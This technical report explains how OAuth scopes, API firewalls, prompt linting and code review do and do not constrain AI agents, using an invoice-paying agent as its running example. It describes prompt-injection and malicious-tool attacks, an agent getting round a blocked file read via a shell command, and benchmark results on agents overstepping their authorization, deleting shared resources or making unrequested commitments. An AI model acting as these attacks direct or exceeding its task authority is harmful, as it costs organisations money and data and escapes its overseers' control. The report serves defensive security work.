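# OAuth scopes, API firewalls, prompt linting and code review as controls on AI agents: what each stops and what it misses

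## The four controls and the agents they are meant to govern

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task given in ordinary language. Organisations use agents to answer support tickets, repair software and process invoices, and often secure them with four controls that come from conventional software. OAuth scopes limit the kinds of request a program may make to a service. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests a service accepts from other programs, and an API firewall filters those requests before they reach the service. Code review is the inspection of source code before release. Prompt linting, the newest of the four, runs automatic checks on the written instructions that steer an agent, just as programmers have long used tools called linters to check source code.

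What each control can stop depends on where it acts in an agent's work. Take an accounts agent that can read invoices, create payments and send e-mail. An employee tells it to pay invoice 4417, for €1,840, to the supplier Harlow Print.

### One run of an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." When a task needs an action, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. The harness, the conventional software around the model that supplies its instructions and context, then executes the call.

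The harness starts a run by assembling a prompt. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the prompt in OpenAI's coding agent contains general instructions, a list of the available tools and their descriptions, some facts about the environment and, last, the user's message. For the accounts agent, the general instructions might include a rule to pay only approved invoices. The tool list would include functions for reading an invoice, creating a payment and sending an e-mail, and the final message would be the employee's sentence about invoice 4417.

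The model's first output is probably a call to read that invoice. The harness sends the request to the accounting service, which returns the supplier's name, the amount, the bank details and any notes the supplier wrote. The harness appends this reply to the prompt and sends the combined text, called the context, back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. If the invoice is complete, the next call may create the payment. If the bank details are missing, it may retrieve an earlier invoice from Harlow Print or e-mail the supplier to ask for them. The loop ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of a tool call, so the employee reads "Invoice 4417 is paid" only after the money has gone. Bolin notes that one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

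The people who run the harness need not write the tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers. The harness asks a server for its list of tools and receives, for each one, a name, a description in plain language and a schema of the arguments it takes. The model picks from the list. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and allows a server to change its list over time, so the tools on offer on Friday may differ from those that somebody approved on Monday. Use is very wide: the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits in July 2026. Under the version they released that month, a request to pay the invoice would look roughly like this, with some required fields omitted:

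```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_payment

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_payment",
   "arguments": {"invoice": "4417", "payee": "Harlow Print",
                 "amount": "1840.00", "currency": "EUR"}}}
```

Instructions can also arrive in the middle of a run. A skill is an installable bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a procedure, such as how the company handles month-end payments. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a format in which each skill is a folder with a main file called SKILL.md. At the start, the harness loads only the name and description of each installed skill. If the model treats a skill as relevant to the task, it reads the main file into the context, and then any further files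 that the main file refers to. The agent's instructions therefore depend partly on which files the model chooses to read during the run.

The system prompt, the tool descriptions, the skill and the supplier's notes on the invoice end up in one body of text. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, in which they plant instructions for the agent in content it reads, such as an e-mail or web page, and the agent follows them. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) traces the weakness to the models' architecture, which does not strictly separate instructions from data. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, give the example of a customer who writes in a support ticket that, to debug the issue, the agent should pull all the logs it can reach, compress them and upload them to an address the customer supplies. An agent processing the ticket may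 take this as part of its job. An attacker could plant the same kind of instruction in an invoice's notes field.

A filter can't remove every outside instruction, because agents need some of them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that a tool description is outside text that has to change what an agent does, since the agent learns from it how to use the tool. They also describe an agent that is asked to summarise an entry in a software project's issue tracker, finds that the entry depends on another one, and summarises both. The user would welcome this. In their account, it differs from an attack in who wrote the text that changed the task and how far the task changed.

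### Where each control acts

Code review takes place before the agent runs. People, or static analyzers that examine code without running it, read the source code of the harness, the tools and the servers. They trace how data moves through the program and look for defects such as unsafe input handling. In the payment request above, code review covers the program that builds the request and the program that receives it.

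Prompt linting also happens before the agent runs. It checks the text that steers the agent: system prompts, templates, instruction files, tool descriptions and skills. A linter might flag a skill that directs the agent to an unknown web address. Anthropic advises users to do a similar check by hand, auditing any skill from a less trusted source before installing it and watching for instructions to connect to outside networks.

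An OAuth scope is a named permission, such as `payments.create`, that belongs to an access token, the credential a client presents to a service. The accounts agent's token carries `invoices.read`, `payments.create` and `mail.send`. When the payment request arrives, the service receiving it checks the token for the payment scope and refuses the request if the scope is missing. An MCP server may use the scopes earlier, to list only the tools they permit the caller to use.

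An API firewall sits between the harness and the service and allows or blocks requests. The term here includes web application firewalls, which look for known attack patterns; API gateways, which check and route requests; and gateways built for agents. The two `Mcp-` lines in the example repeat the method and the tool's name outside the message body, partly so that a gateway can act on them without parsing the body.

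None of the four acts at the point where the model, with the invoice now in its context, settles on the next call.

### The assumption the controls share

In conventional software, developers fix the possible behaviour in advance. A payment program may contain thousands of branches, but they are all in the source code before it runs. Errico and colleagues identify this as the premise of secure code review and static analysis, because a reviewer can learn what the program can do by studying its source. An agent's behaviour, they write, depends on its instructions, the task and the data it processes during the run, and nobody can determine the exact sequence of tool calls beforehand.

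The three authors work for Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, which sell compliance and security products, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that older methods fall short. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in the University of Chicago paper *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, also reach that conclusion. They argue that traditional defences as a class assume behaviour that people can model and constrain with predefined policies. Christodorescu and colleagues, from Google and several universities, make the same point by comparing agents with phone apps. An Android developer writes an app for a fixed purpose and picks its permissions from a list, and an analyst can then read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such program to read, and nobody can tell which permissions it should have until someone states the task.

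Each control relies on the premise differently. An administrator who grants a scope such as `payments.create` to a conventional payment program knows a good deal about how it will be used, because the program's code decides which payments it will make. If an agent has the same scope, the administrator knows only that the agent can make payments. Similarly, a firewall that accepts well-formed payment requests could rely on the program behind them to make those requests for the right reasons. Errico and colleagues observe that input validation does not protect against malicious instructions in validly formatted text. Prompt linting inherits the premise from code linting. A linter can check every line of the system prompt, but the system prompt is only the first part of what the model will read.

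OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates the difference with an invoice process that will stop unless someone renews a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. An employee recognises that renewing means a new contract and asks a manager. Conventional software halts because no rule covers the case. An agent may infer that renewing would help complete the task and try to pay for it. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, every technical check passes.

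Yet people buy agents for this readiness to carry on. Errico and colleagues call the dynamic behaviour a core feature: users expect an agent to try another way when it meets an error and to find information it lacks. A harness that allowed only one fixed sequence of calls would restore the old assumption and most of the limits of the old software. That trade-off may be worthwhile for paying routine invoices, but not for tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance.

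### Non-determinism and unreviewed context

Writers on agent security often say that agents are hard to control because they are "non-deterministic", meaning only that the same input can lead to different actions. A model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text, and the software that runs it usually picks among them at random. Some variation remains even without the random choice. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that differences in floating-point arithmetic and hardware can still lead to inconsistent behaviour, even with an identical history. Small differences also compound because, as *GraphACM* (2026) points out, once two runs diverge, their later actions no longer respond to the same conditions.

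Two studies from early 2026 measured the effect. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The models produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions in every ten runs on identical input. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used 19 tasks closer to office work, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings. Six models attempted each task ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call.

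Yagubyan scored the runs in two ways. The first score compares the order in which two runs used their tools. It counts the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from one. If one run reads the invoice and pays, while another reads the invoice, reads an older invoice and then pays, they differ by one insertion, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The second score is the share of arguments on which two runs agree at the same step. Averaged over all tasks and models, the score was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. For vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the argument score fell to 0.52.

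These figures come from older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact values are weak evidence about current agents. The pattern is also milder than it first appears, because much of the variation in arguments was in wording or date formats, and it did not predict whether a run succeeded. Variation in tool choice was a better predictor. Tasks with a stable order of tool calls succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. However, none of the simulated tools moved money, and a payment leaves less room for harmless variation than a search query.

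Randomness makes an agent harder to test, since one that behaved well in ten trials may behave differently in the eleventh, but the larger security problem is that an agent's behaviour depends on context nobody has reviewed. Even a fully deterministic accounts agent could follow an instruction planted in a supplier's notes, and it would then do so every time it received the same context. The reviewers who approved the agent could not have inspected those notes, because the supplier had not yet written them.

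*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, equates any untrusted text an agent retrieves with executable code. This is somewhat overstated, because a processor runs every valid instruction, whereas a model may ignore a planted one. The comparison does fit in one respect, since conventional software has faced a similar problem. Web browsers constantly load scripts from strangers, and Christodorescu and colleagues recall that browser makers responded by having the browser identify which site a script came from and confine it accordingly. For an agent, they write, the origin of an instruction is hard to establish, and confinement is missing or works only with some probability.

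### What remains ordinary software

Only the model departs from the old assumption. The harness, the tools, the MCP servers and the payment service are ordinary programs with source code, credentials and network traffic, and they fail as other programs do. Errico and colleagues list several cases. A bug in an MCP connection at Asana, which makes project-management software, exposed data across customer accounts. A package called mcp-remote, with more than 437,000 downloads, allowed a malicious server to run code on the user's machine. Researchers at the security company Knostic found over 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication. Code review is meant to catch defects like the first two, and the third is a lapse in access control.

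When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on agent security, commenters widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity remain relevant and need adapting (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*). Tran and colleagues criticize static rules but want to keep them for high-stakes actions, because a fixed rule outside the agent applies regardless of what the model has read. The accounts agent's token, for example, has no scope for changing payroll records, so the payroll service refuses such a change even if a planted instruction or a mistaken inference leads the model to request it.

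## Setting out what the agent may do and how it can go wrong

Task authority is the set of concrete actions that the user's task permits. OpenAI's enterprise guide distinguishes it from the agent's credentials: "A runtime credential is not task authority." With `payments.create` in its token, the accounts agent could pay any supplier any amount and the services would accept the request, but the employee asked for only one payment of €1,840 to Harlow Print.

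### Writing down task authority

Employees rarely spell out what an agent has the authority to do in a task, because a colleague would infer most of it. But anyone checking whether a control worked needs a written statement of that authority to compare with what the agent did.

Two recent benchmarks suggest a format. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, use an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and actions that fall outside it. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, describe the boundary of a task as B = (D, T, S, H), where D is the data the agent may access, T the tools it may use, S the scope of the task and H how long it may go on acting. Together, the two schemes give this for invoice 4417:

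| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Pay invoice 4417, for €1,840, to Harlow Print |
| Completion | The accounting service shows one payment of €1,840 against invoice 4417 |
| Data | Invoice 4417; earlier Harlow Print invoices if 4417 lacks a detail |
| Tools | Read an invoice; create a payment; e-mail Harlow Print or the employee with a question about this invoice |
| Scope | One payment, to the account the company already has on file for Harlow Print |
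| Time | Until the payment goes through or the employee cancels it |
| Outside the task | Changing supplier records, paying anyone else, sending bank details to third parties, entering into contracts |

The bank account entry matters most, although the employee never mentioned an account. Invoices come from outside the company, so an account number on an invoice is only the sender's claim. If it differs from the number on file, the agent has no authority to proceed and the employee must decide.

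Other entries require judgement. *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark that compares the tools an agent calls with the minimum the task requires, distinguishes the scope implied by a user's literal words from the scope the user would want. Taken literally, the instruction does not cover opening earlier invoices, but many employees would prefer that to an agent that stops. In the *OverAct* tests, exact permission lists substantially reduced the agents' scope without lowering task completion. *OverAct* treats these lists as an upper bound on what a remedy could achieve, because whoever writes one must already know which tools the task will need.

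The list of forbidden actions in the table's last row can never be complete. Zhang and colleagues drew theirs from documented incidents, and they acknowledge that an agent may overstep in ways their lists omit. Such a list is good enough for scoring a test, but for enforcement the company has to rely on the rows that list what the agent may do and treat everything else as outside the task.

### Six failure cases

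1. The agent takes an action the task never called for. It finds two records for Harlow Print, assumes that one is a duplicate and deletes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar incident with the company's coding agent. A user asked it to "clean up old branches" of a software project, and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

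2. The agent takes the right kind of action with the wrong details. It pays €1,840 against invoice 4417, but to another account, perhaps because a note on the invoice announced new bank details or because it confused Harlow Print with a supplier of a similar name. In another incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the computing job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else.

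3. The agent combines allowed actions harmfully. It reads Harlow Print's bank details, which it needs for the payment, and then e-mails them to an address outside the company.

4. The agent acts by a route that no checkpoint sees. Suppose the harness also lets it run shell commands, which are direct instructions to the operating system. It could then write a script that contacts an outside server, and a gateway in front of the e-mail service would never receive the request. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounts a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Its file-reading tools refused to open a file of credentials, so the agent turned to a shell command to print the file.

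5. A tool changes after somebody approved it. The company reviews an e-mail tool in spring, and an update in autumn adds a hidden recipient to every message. Errico and colleagues report that this happened in September 2025 with an unofficial MCP server for the e-mail service Postmark, which had 1,500 downloads a week. The agent's own request looks the same before and after such a change.

6. With no attacker involved, the agent commits the company to something new. The document-signing subscription lapses, and the agent pays to renew it so that it can go on processing invoices.

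### Three sources of failure

A wrong payment can result from a forged note, a corrupted tool or a careless name match. Errico and colleagues group such causes under three types of adversary: outsiders who plant content, suppliers of compromised tools, and the agent itself when it oversteps while trying to help.

An outsider can plant content without access to the agent by writing somewhere the agent will read, such as a support ticket, a calendar entry or a shared document. Anyone who can submit an invoice can do this to the accounts agent. The attacker may want a payment to their own account (case 2) or the removal of data (cases 3 and 4).

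The supplier of a tool has more power. Errico and colleagues point out that a locally installed MCP server often runs without isolation and with all the user's permissions, so a malicious one can read files without involving the model. It can also mislead the model through its replies. In their demonstration, one of a server's tools returned genuine software documentation. A second tool, for sending feedback, returned a request to submit the full contents of certain configuration files, supposedly required by the company's IT department. The official MCP registry offers little protection, because a publisher only has to prove that it controls a code repository or a domain.

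Case 5 can also happen without a malicious supplier. OpenAI warns that a routine update may give a read-only connector the ability to change data. According to Errico and colleagues, almost all harnesses give the agent such new tools immediately.

An agent can overstep without planted text or a bad tool, by making well-formed calls that comply with the available policies but fall outside its task. Errico and colleagues distinguish overstepping from software bugs, which contradict a program's logic, and from misconfigurations, which expose abilities nobody meant to grant. The renewal in case 6, which is OpenAI's example, falls outside the task because signing a contract has legal consequences. A payment limit cannot set this boundary, because the company would object to the contract at any price. OpenAI's remedy is to let routine invoices proceed and require separate approval for new commitments.

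Anthropic divides this third source further. An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. The deleted supplier record in case 1 could be either. Anthropic also lists a model that pursues its own goal. When it introduced auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, Anthropic said it had not seen this in practice. Its response is to block the action, whatever the cause.

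Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents to measure how often agents overstep. Each task had a permitted way to finish and a forbidden action that the agent was technically able to take. They ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures from their instructions or surroundings (23.5%) than under malicious injected instructions (17.6%).

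The 19.2% figure does not predict how often a company's own agent will overstep, because every task was derived from a case in which some agent had already done so. Nor does it measure damage, since more than a third of the breaches came from tasks in which the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, such as reacting to the user's own code submission. Even so, the comparison between ordinary and malicious pressure shows that a company that prepares only for attackers would miss much of the problem.

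Cao and colleagues report much higher rates. Each of their 648 tasks can be completed by permitted means but also offers a tempting, forbidden shortcut. In one, an agent asked to draft a follow-up e-mail has the contact record it needs, but can also search private customer histories and a manager's mailbox. The more capable of their 13 models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks analyzed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the breaches were mostly avoidable. The selection of tasks raises these rates, because a task normally entered the benchmark only if at least two of eight trial runs had taken a forbidden step. Cao and colleagues therefore call it a stress test and make no claim about ordinary deployments.

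Cao and colleagues found that better models overstepped more, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no relation between completing tasks and overstepping. The choice of models probably explains much of this apparent disagreement. Llama 4 Maverick, the most restrained model in the Cao study, overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed only 27% of them, and an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. Three of the four models in the Zhang study completed about 95% of their tasks, which leaves less variation in capability to compare.

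### Sequences in which every step is allowed

In case 3, each action can pass its own check. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) define this problem formally in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. A trace is the finite sequence of actions in a run, t = a₁a₂…aₙ. Each action has a guard, a condition on the system's state when the agent takes that action. The trace is locally authorized if every action's guard holds when the agent takes it. A global policy, Φ, expresses what the user authorized for the run as a whole. A compositional authorization failure is a locally authorized trace that violates Φ.

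Suppose the guards check only the token's scopes and whether the invoice has approval. Case 3 then looks like this:

```
a1  read_invoice(4417)                         guard holds: invoices.read
a2  create_payment(4417, 1840.00)              guard holds: payments.create,

approved invoice
a3  send_email(outside address, bank details)  guard holds: mail.send
```

Let Φ require that bank details read during the run go only to the payment service. The sequences a₁ and a₁a₂ satisfy Φ, but a₁a₂a₃ violates it, although all three guards hold. A stricter guard on a₃ could search the message for account numbers. To apply Φ, it would also need information showing that the number came from a₁, because the company may have good reason to e-mail its own account number to a customer. A check that uses only the current request lacks this information, which is in the history of the run.

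Pandey and colleagues tested a failure of this kind on a live agent using the open model Qwen3-30B. In the test, a calendar task, the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Each action was permissible by itself, but in 22 of 60 runs the agent's disclosures together exceeded the limit. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose made no significant difference, leaving 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that tracked the running total eliminated the failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model. These results come from one synthetic task.

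Their central theorem concerns a different failure, one that nobody can see in a single run. A scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but the reason for a busy slot must not influence what it offers. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, identical except that the meeting is a confidential interview, it offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable by itself, and only a comparison reveals that the secret affected the outcome. For any two runs t and t′, the policy is:

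```
if    low(t) = low(t′)  and  D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′))
then  α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))
```

Here *low* stands for the declared purpose and other non-sensitive inputs, *hi* for the sensitive context, and *D* for the part of that context the agent may use for that purpose. *Obs* is what the agent discloses, and *α* selects the features of the disclosure that matter to the policy. If everything the agent may take into account is the same in two runs, what it reveals must also be the same.

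Any single run satisfies the condition when compared with itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run, so it detects no violations of this policy, however capable its model is.

Nine language models tested as judges behaved as the theorem predicts. When they saw one action at a time, eight never blocked the scheduling leak in 30 trials each. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it in three trials and a harmless version in one. When the same models saw both runs together, eight caught the leak every time and Llama 4 Maverick caught it in 17 of 30 trials.

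A company that tolerates false alarms could get around the theorem by blocking every disclosure after the agent reads something sensitive. The theorem also does not show that agents often leak in this way, and Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A check that keeps a record of earlier actions can still catch case 3, because that violation lies within one run.

### Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel

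A company can recognise the conditions for case 3 before the agent runs. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If one agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which let an agent read public issues written by an attacker, open private code and publish it in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

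The accounts agent meets all three conditions with permissions that look routine. `invoices.read` returns bank details and suppliers' notes in the same reply, and `mail.send` lets the agent write to anyone. The conditions can also be spread across separate systems. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects one agent to e-mail, customer support and a data warehouse. An attacker who puts an instruction in a support ticket can then use the agent to reach the warehouse, which the attacker could not contact directly.

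Willison considers the outward channel the easiest of the three to remove, because an agent remains useful without it. Finding every outward channel is harder. Willison describes a 2026 attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. An attacker could make it include an external image in one of these messages, and when the user opened the message, the request for the image carried data to the attacker's server. Restricting the accounts agent to internal addresses might therefore leave a similar gap.

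Willison wrote in 2025 that a model would very probably obey an instruction planted in a web page. Some recent systems resist such instructions much better. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios against recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, attackers can keep inventing scenarios that the tests didn't cover. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that auto mode's check would stop a malicious software package if installing it looked like a normal step in running a project's tests.

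The trifecta describes data theft, and an agent that lacks one of its elements can still do other damage. An attacker needs only a note the agent will read and a payment tool the agent can use to divert the payment in case 2, so removing `mail.send` would not prevent it.

### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI suggests three measures of how much damage a failure could do. The reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and outside destinations open to the agent. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the company enforces its controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can finish before it needs a new decision from a person or system independent of it.

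The accounts agent's reachable surface includes every invoice its token can open, every payee the payment service accepts and every e-mail address. Suppose the payment service refuses any payment above €5,000 unless a manager approves it. The reachable data and addresses stay the same, but the blast radius shrinks. The maximum completed effect may still be far more than €5,000, because an agent caught in a loop could make fifty smaller payments before anyone looked, so the company would also need a limit on the total. Similarly, OpenAI notes that requiring approval for outgoing e-mail does not undo the reading of sensitive data or close other routes by which the data could leave.

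Several agents together can affect more than any of them can alone. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege, the principle of giving a component only the permissions its task needs, misses this because reviewers consider permissions one at a time. For example, an accounts agent with no access to source code may still influence an engineering agent by writing to a file that the engineering agent reads.

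Parisel measures the distance between two actions on a tree of the organisation's units. If D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, the distance is F × 2^−(2D+1), where F rises from 1 to 2 with sensitivity. For example, suppose F is 2, the company is at depth 0 and the finance department is at depth 1. Invoices and payroll records are both in finance, so they are 2 × 1/8 = 0.25 apart. Invoices and source code share only the company as a whole, so they are 2 × 1/2 = 1 apart. Two agents that can exchange messages, or one of which can write what the other reads, count as linked if the largest distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold chosen by the company. A link shows where permissions could combine across departments, but not that any data has moved or that one agent can command the other.

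## Granting access with OAuth scopes

What the accounts agent can access depends first on its credentials. Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's data usually took that person's password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) explains that this gave the application far more access than it needed, and that the owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which locked out every other application too. OAuth replaces the password with an access token that carries specific permissions and expires.

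OAuth defines four roles. The employee who grants access is the resource owner, and the harness that asks for it is the client. The resource server holds the data and functions, and the authorization server issues the tokens. If the company has put one MCP server in front of its invoices, payments and mail, that server is the resource server, and the company's login system is the authorization server.

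### From the first request to a token

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers plan the next for 30 March 2027. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the accounts agent gets its token as follows:

1. The harness sends a request without a token. The MCP server replies with status 401 and the address of a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts. The reply should also name the scopes the request needs.
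2. The harness identifies itself to the authorization server with a client ID. An administrator can register the harness in advance. If the two sides have had no earlier contact, the client ID can be a web address from which the authorization server downloads a description of the harness.
3. The harness opens a browser page at the authorization server. The employee logs in, sees the requested scopes and approves them.
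4. The authorization server returns a one-time code through the browser, and the harness exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The harness repeats its original request with the token, and attaches the token to every later request.

Several rules protect this exchange. The harness creates a random secret, sends only a hash of it in step 3 and reveals the secret in step 4, so someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it. If the authorization server sends its identity with the code, the harness must check that the identity matches the server it meant to use. Otherwise an attacker who runs one authorization server could collect codes issued by another. The harness must also name the MCP server in both requests, so that the authorization server can restrict the token to that MCP server.

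The employee consents once, but the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the employee never pictured (Dissanayaka, 2026, *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*). The accounts agent may well have received its token before invoice 4417 existed. OAuth is designed to work this way. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorization server evaluates the access policy only when it creates a token, so each service doesn't have to evaluate it on every request.

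### What the server checks

When the payment request arrives, the server applies a rule like this one:

```
accept(request, token)  if and only if
      signature(token) is valid
  and now < expiry(token)
  and audience(token) = this server
  and scope_needed(request) ∈ scopes(token)
```

A valid signature shows that the authorization server issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. Some tokens are only reference numbers, which the server checks with the authorization server instead. The audience is the server the token was issued for. If the token is invalid or has expired, the server must reply with status 401. If the token is valid but lacks the required scope, the server should reply with status 403 and name the missing scope. The token has `payments.create`, the scope needed to pay invoice 4417, so the server accepts the request.

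A planted instruction can't add a scope to a signed token, but the rule never receives:

- the task, so a payment for invoice 4417 and a payment for anything else look alike;
- the reason for the call, because the harness sends a tool name and arguments and not the note or the inference that led the model to choose them;
- the history of the run, such as whether the agent has just read bank details or has already paid this invoice.

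*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that a scope such as `email.send` does not specify the recipient or limit the content. A payment with the wrong amount or payee passes for the same reason. The paper also notes that a call valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth, and a token has no field for the call's position in the task.

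Under the MCP specification, a client that acts for a user should respond to a 403 reply for a missing scope by asking for a new token with more scopes, a procedure called step-up authorization. The new request combines the scopes the client asked for before with the missing one, so an agent's token tends to gain scopes as the agent takes on new tasks. Suppose a planted note leads the accounts agent to try to delete a supplier record. The server refuses, and the employee may then see a browser page asking for permission to change supplier records. Dissanayaka calls this "human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller". The procedure establishes that someone approved the scope, but not whether the agent should have requested it. The company can prevent this by setting the authorization server never to offer that scope to the accounts agent.

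The first token can also be too broad. If the server's opening reply names no scopes, the harness requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but if the developers list every scope, the server will issue broad tokens by default.

### How many connections use it

Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the harness should take their credentials from the local environment instead. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. An API key is a fixed secret that works until someone replaces it, and it often gives access to a whole account.

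The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge the gap. In their November 2026 roadmap, they write that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, and that the present design assumes a person with a browser is there to give consent. No such person is there when an agent starts at night to process the day's invoices. One answer is an extension that the maintainers now class as stable (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It lets a company grant access centrally, so employees' servers are connected at first login without their approving each one. This removes a prompt that many people would click through anyway, but the administrator's choice of scopes then matters more because no employee reviews it.

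### Narrowing the grant

A company that uses OAuth still has to decide what each token permits, how long it lasts and who holds it. The breadth of the token matters most when the model itself goes wrong, either by following a planted instruction or by exceeding its task. In the attack on GitHub's MCP server, the agent could read private code because, as Ganesan notes, one token covered every repository the user could reach. The accounts agent could instead receive a separate token for each kind of task. Routine payments need `invoices.read` and `payments.create`, while a query to a supplier needs `invoices.read` and `mail.send`.

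The authorization server needs information about the task to issue such tokens. Surapani and colleagues recommend splitting the credential in two. The agent permanently holds one part, which proves only which program it is, and receives the other, which authorizes it to act, after a check of the user, the policy and the proposed call. They warn that too many approval requests tire users and lead to broad "remember my approval" grants, which would give the agent a wide token again.

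The agent also needs its own identity. If the harness uses the employee's login, the payment log lists the employee as the payer even when the agent made the payment, and the company can't suspend the agent's access without also suspending the employee's. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) distinguishes impersonation, where a service can't tell the user from whoever is acting for the user, from delegation, where the token names both. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires delegation for agents. A separate identity doesn't block payments, but an investigator can use it to find out whether the employee or the agent made one.

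Other measures deal with stolen tokens. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which malicious versions of Nx, a software package for developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, using AI tools installed there to search for them. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it until it expires. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends short lifetimes. Refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens, last longer. A desktop application can't reliably keep a secret, so the document requires the authorization server to replace the application's refresh token after each use.

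However, a token that expires after a fixed time can outlast the task it was issued for. If the accounts agent's token lasts an hour and the payment to Harlow Print takes two minutes, the agent can keep creating payments for another 58 minutes.

Sender-constrained tokens are less useful to a thief. The best-known scheme is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the client holds a private key and signs a small proof for each request. The server rejects a token sent without that proof. The MCP maintainers have not yet finalised their version. The proof covers the type of request and the address but not the body, and in MCP every tool call is a POST request to the server's one address. The proof therefore does not show whether a call reads an invoice or makes a payment. More importantly, DPoP does not protect against a planted instruction, because the harness that holds the key will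 sign whatever request the model makes.

Audience binding stops a malicious MCP server from taking the token an agent presents and using it at another service that trusts the same login system. MCP servers must reject tokens issued for anyone else, and must not forward the agent's token to the services behind them. According to the change list of the Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must also not reuse the credentials from their registration with a different authorization server. As a side effect of audience binding, the company's MCP server uses its own credential when it calls the bank, so the bank sees the MCP server and not the agent or the employee. The agent's scopes then limit what it can do at the bank only as far as the MCP server's code enforces them.

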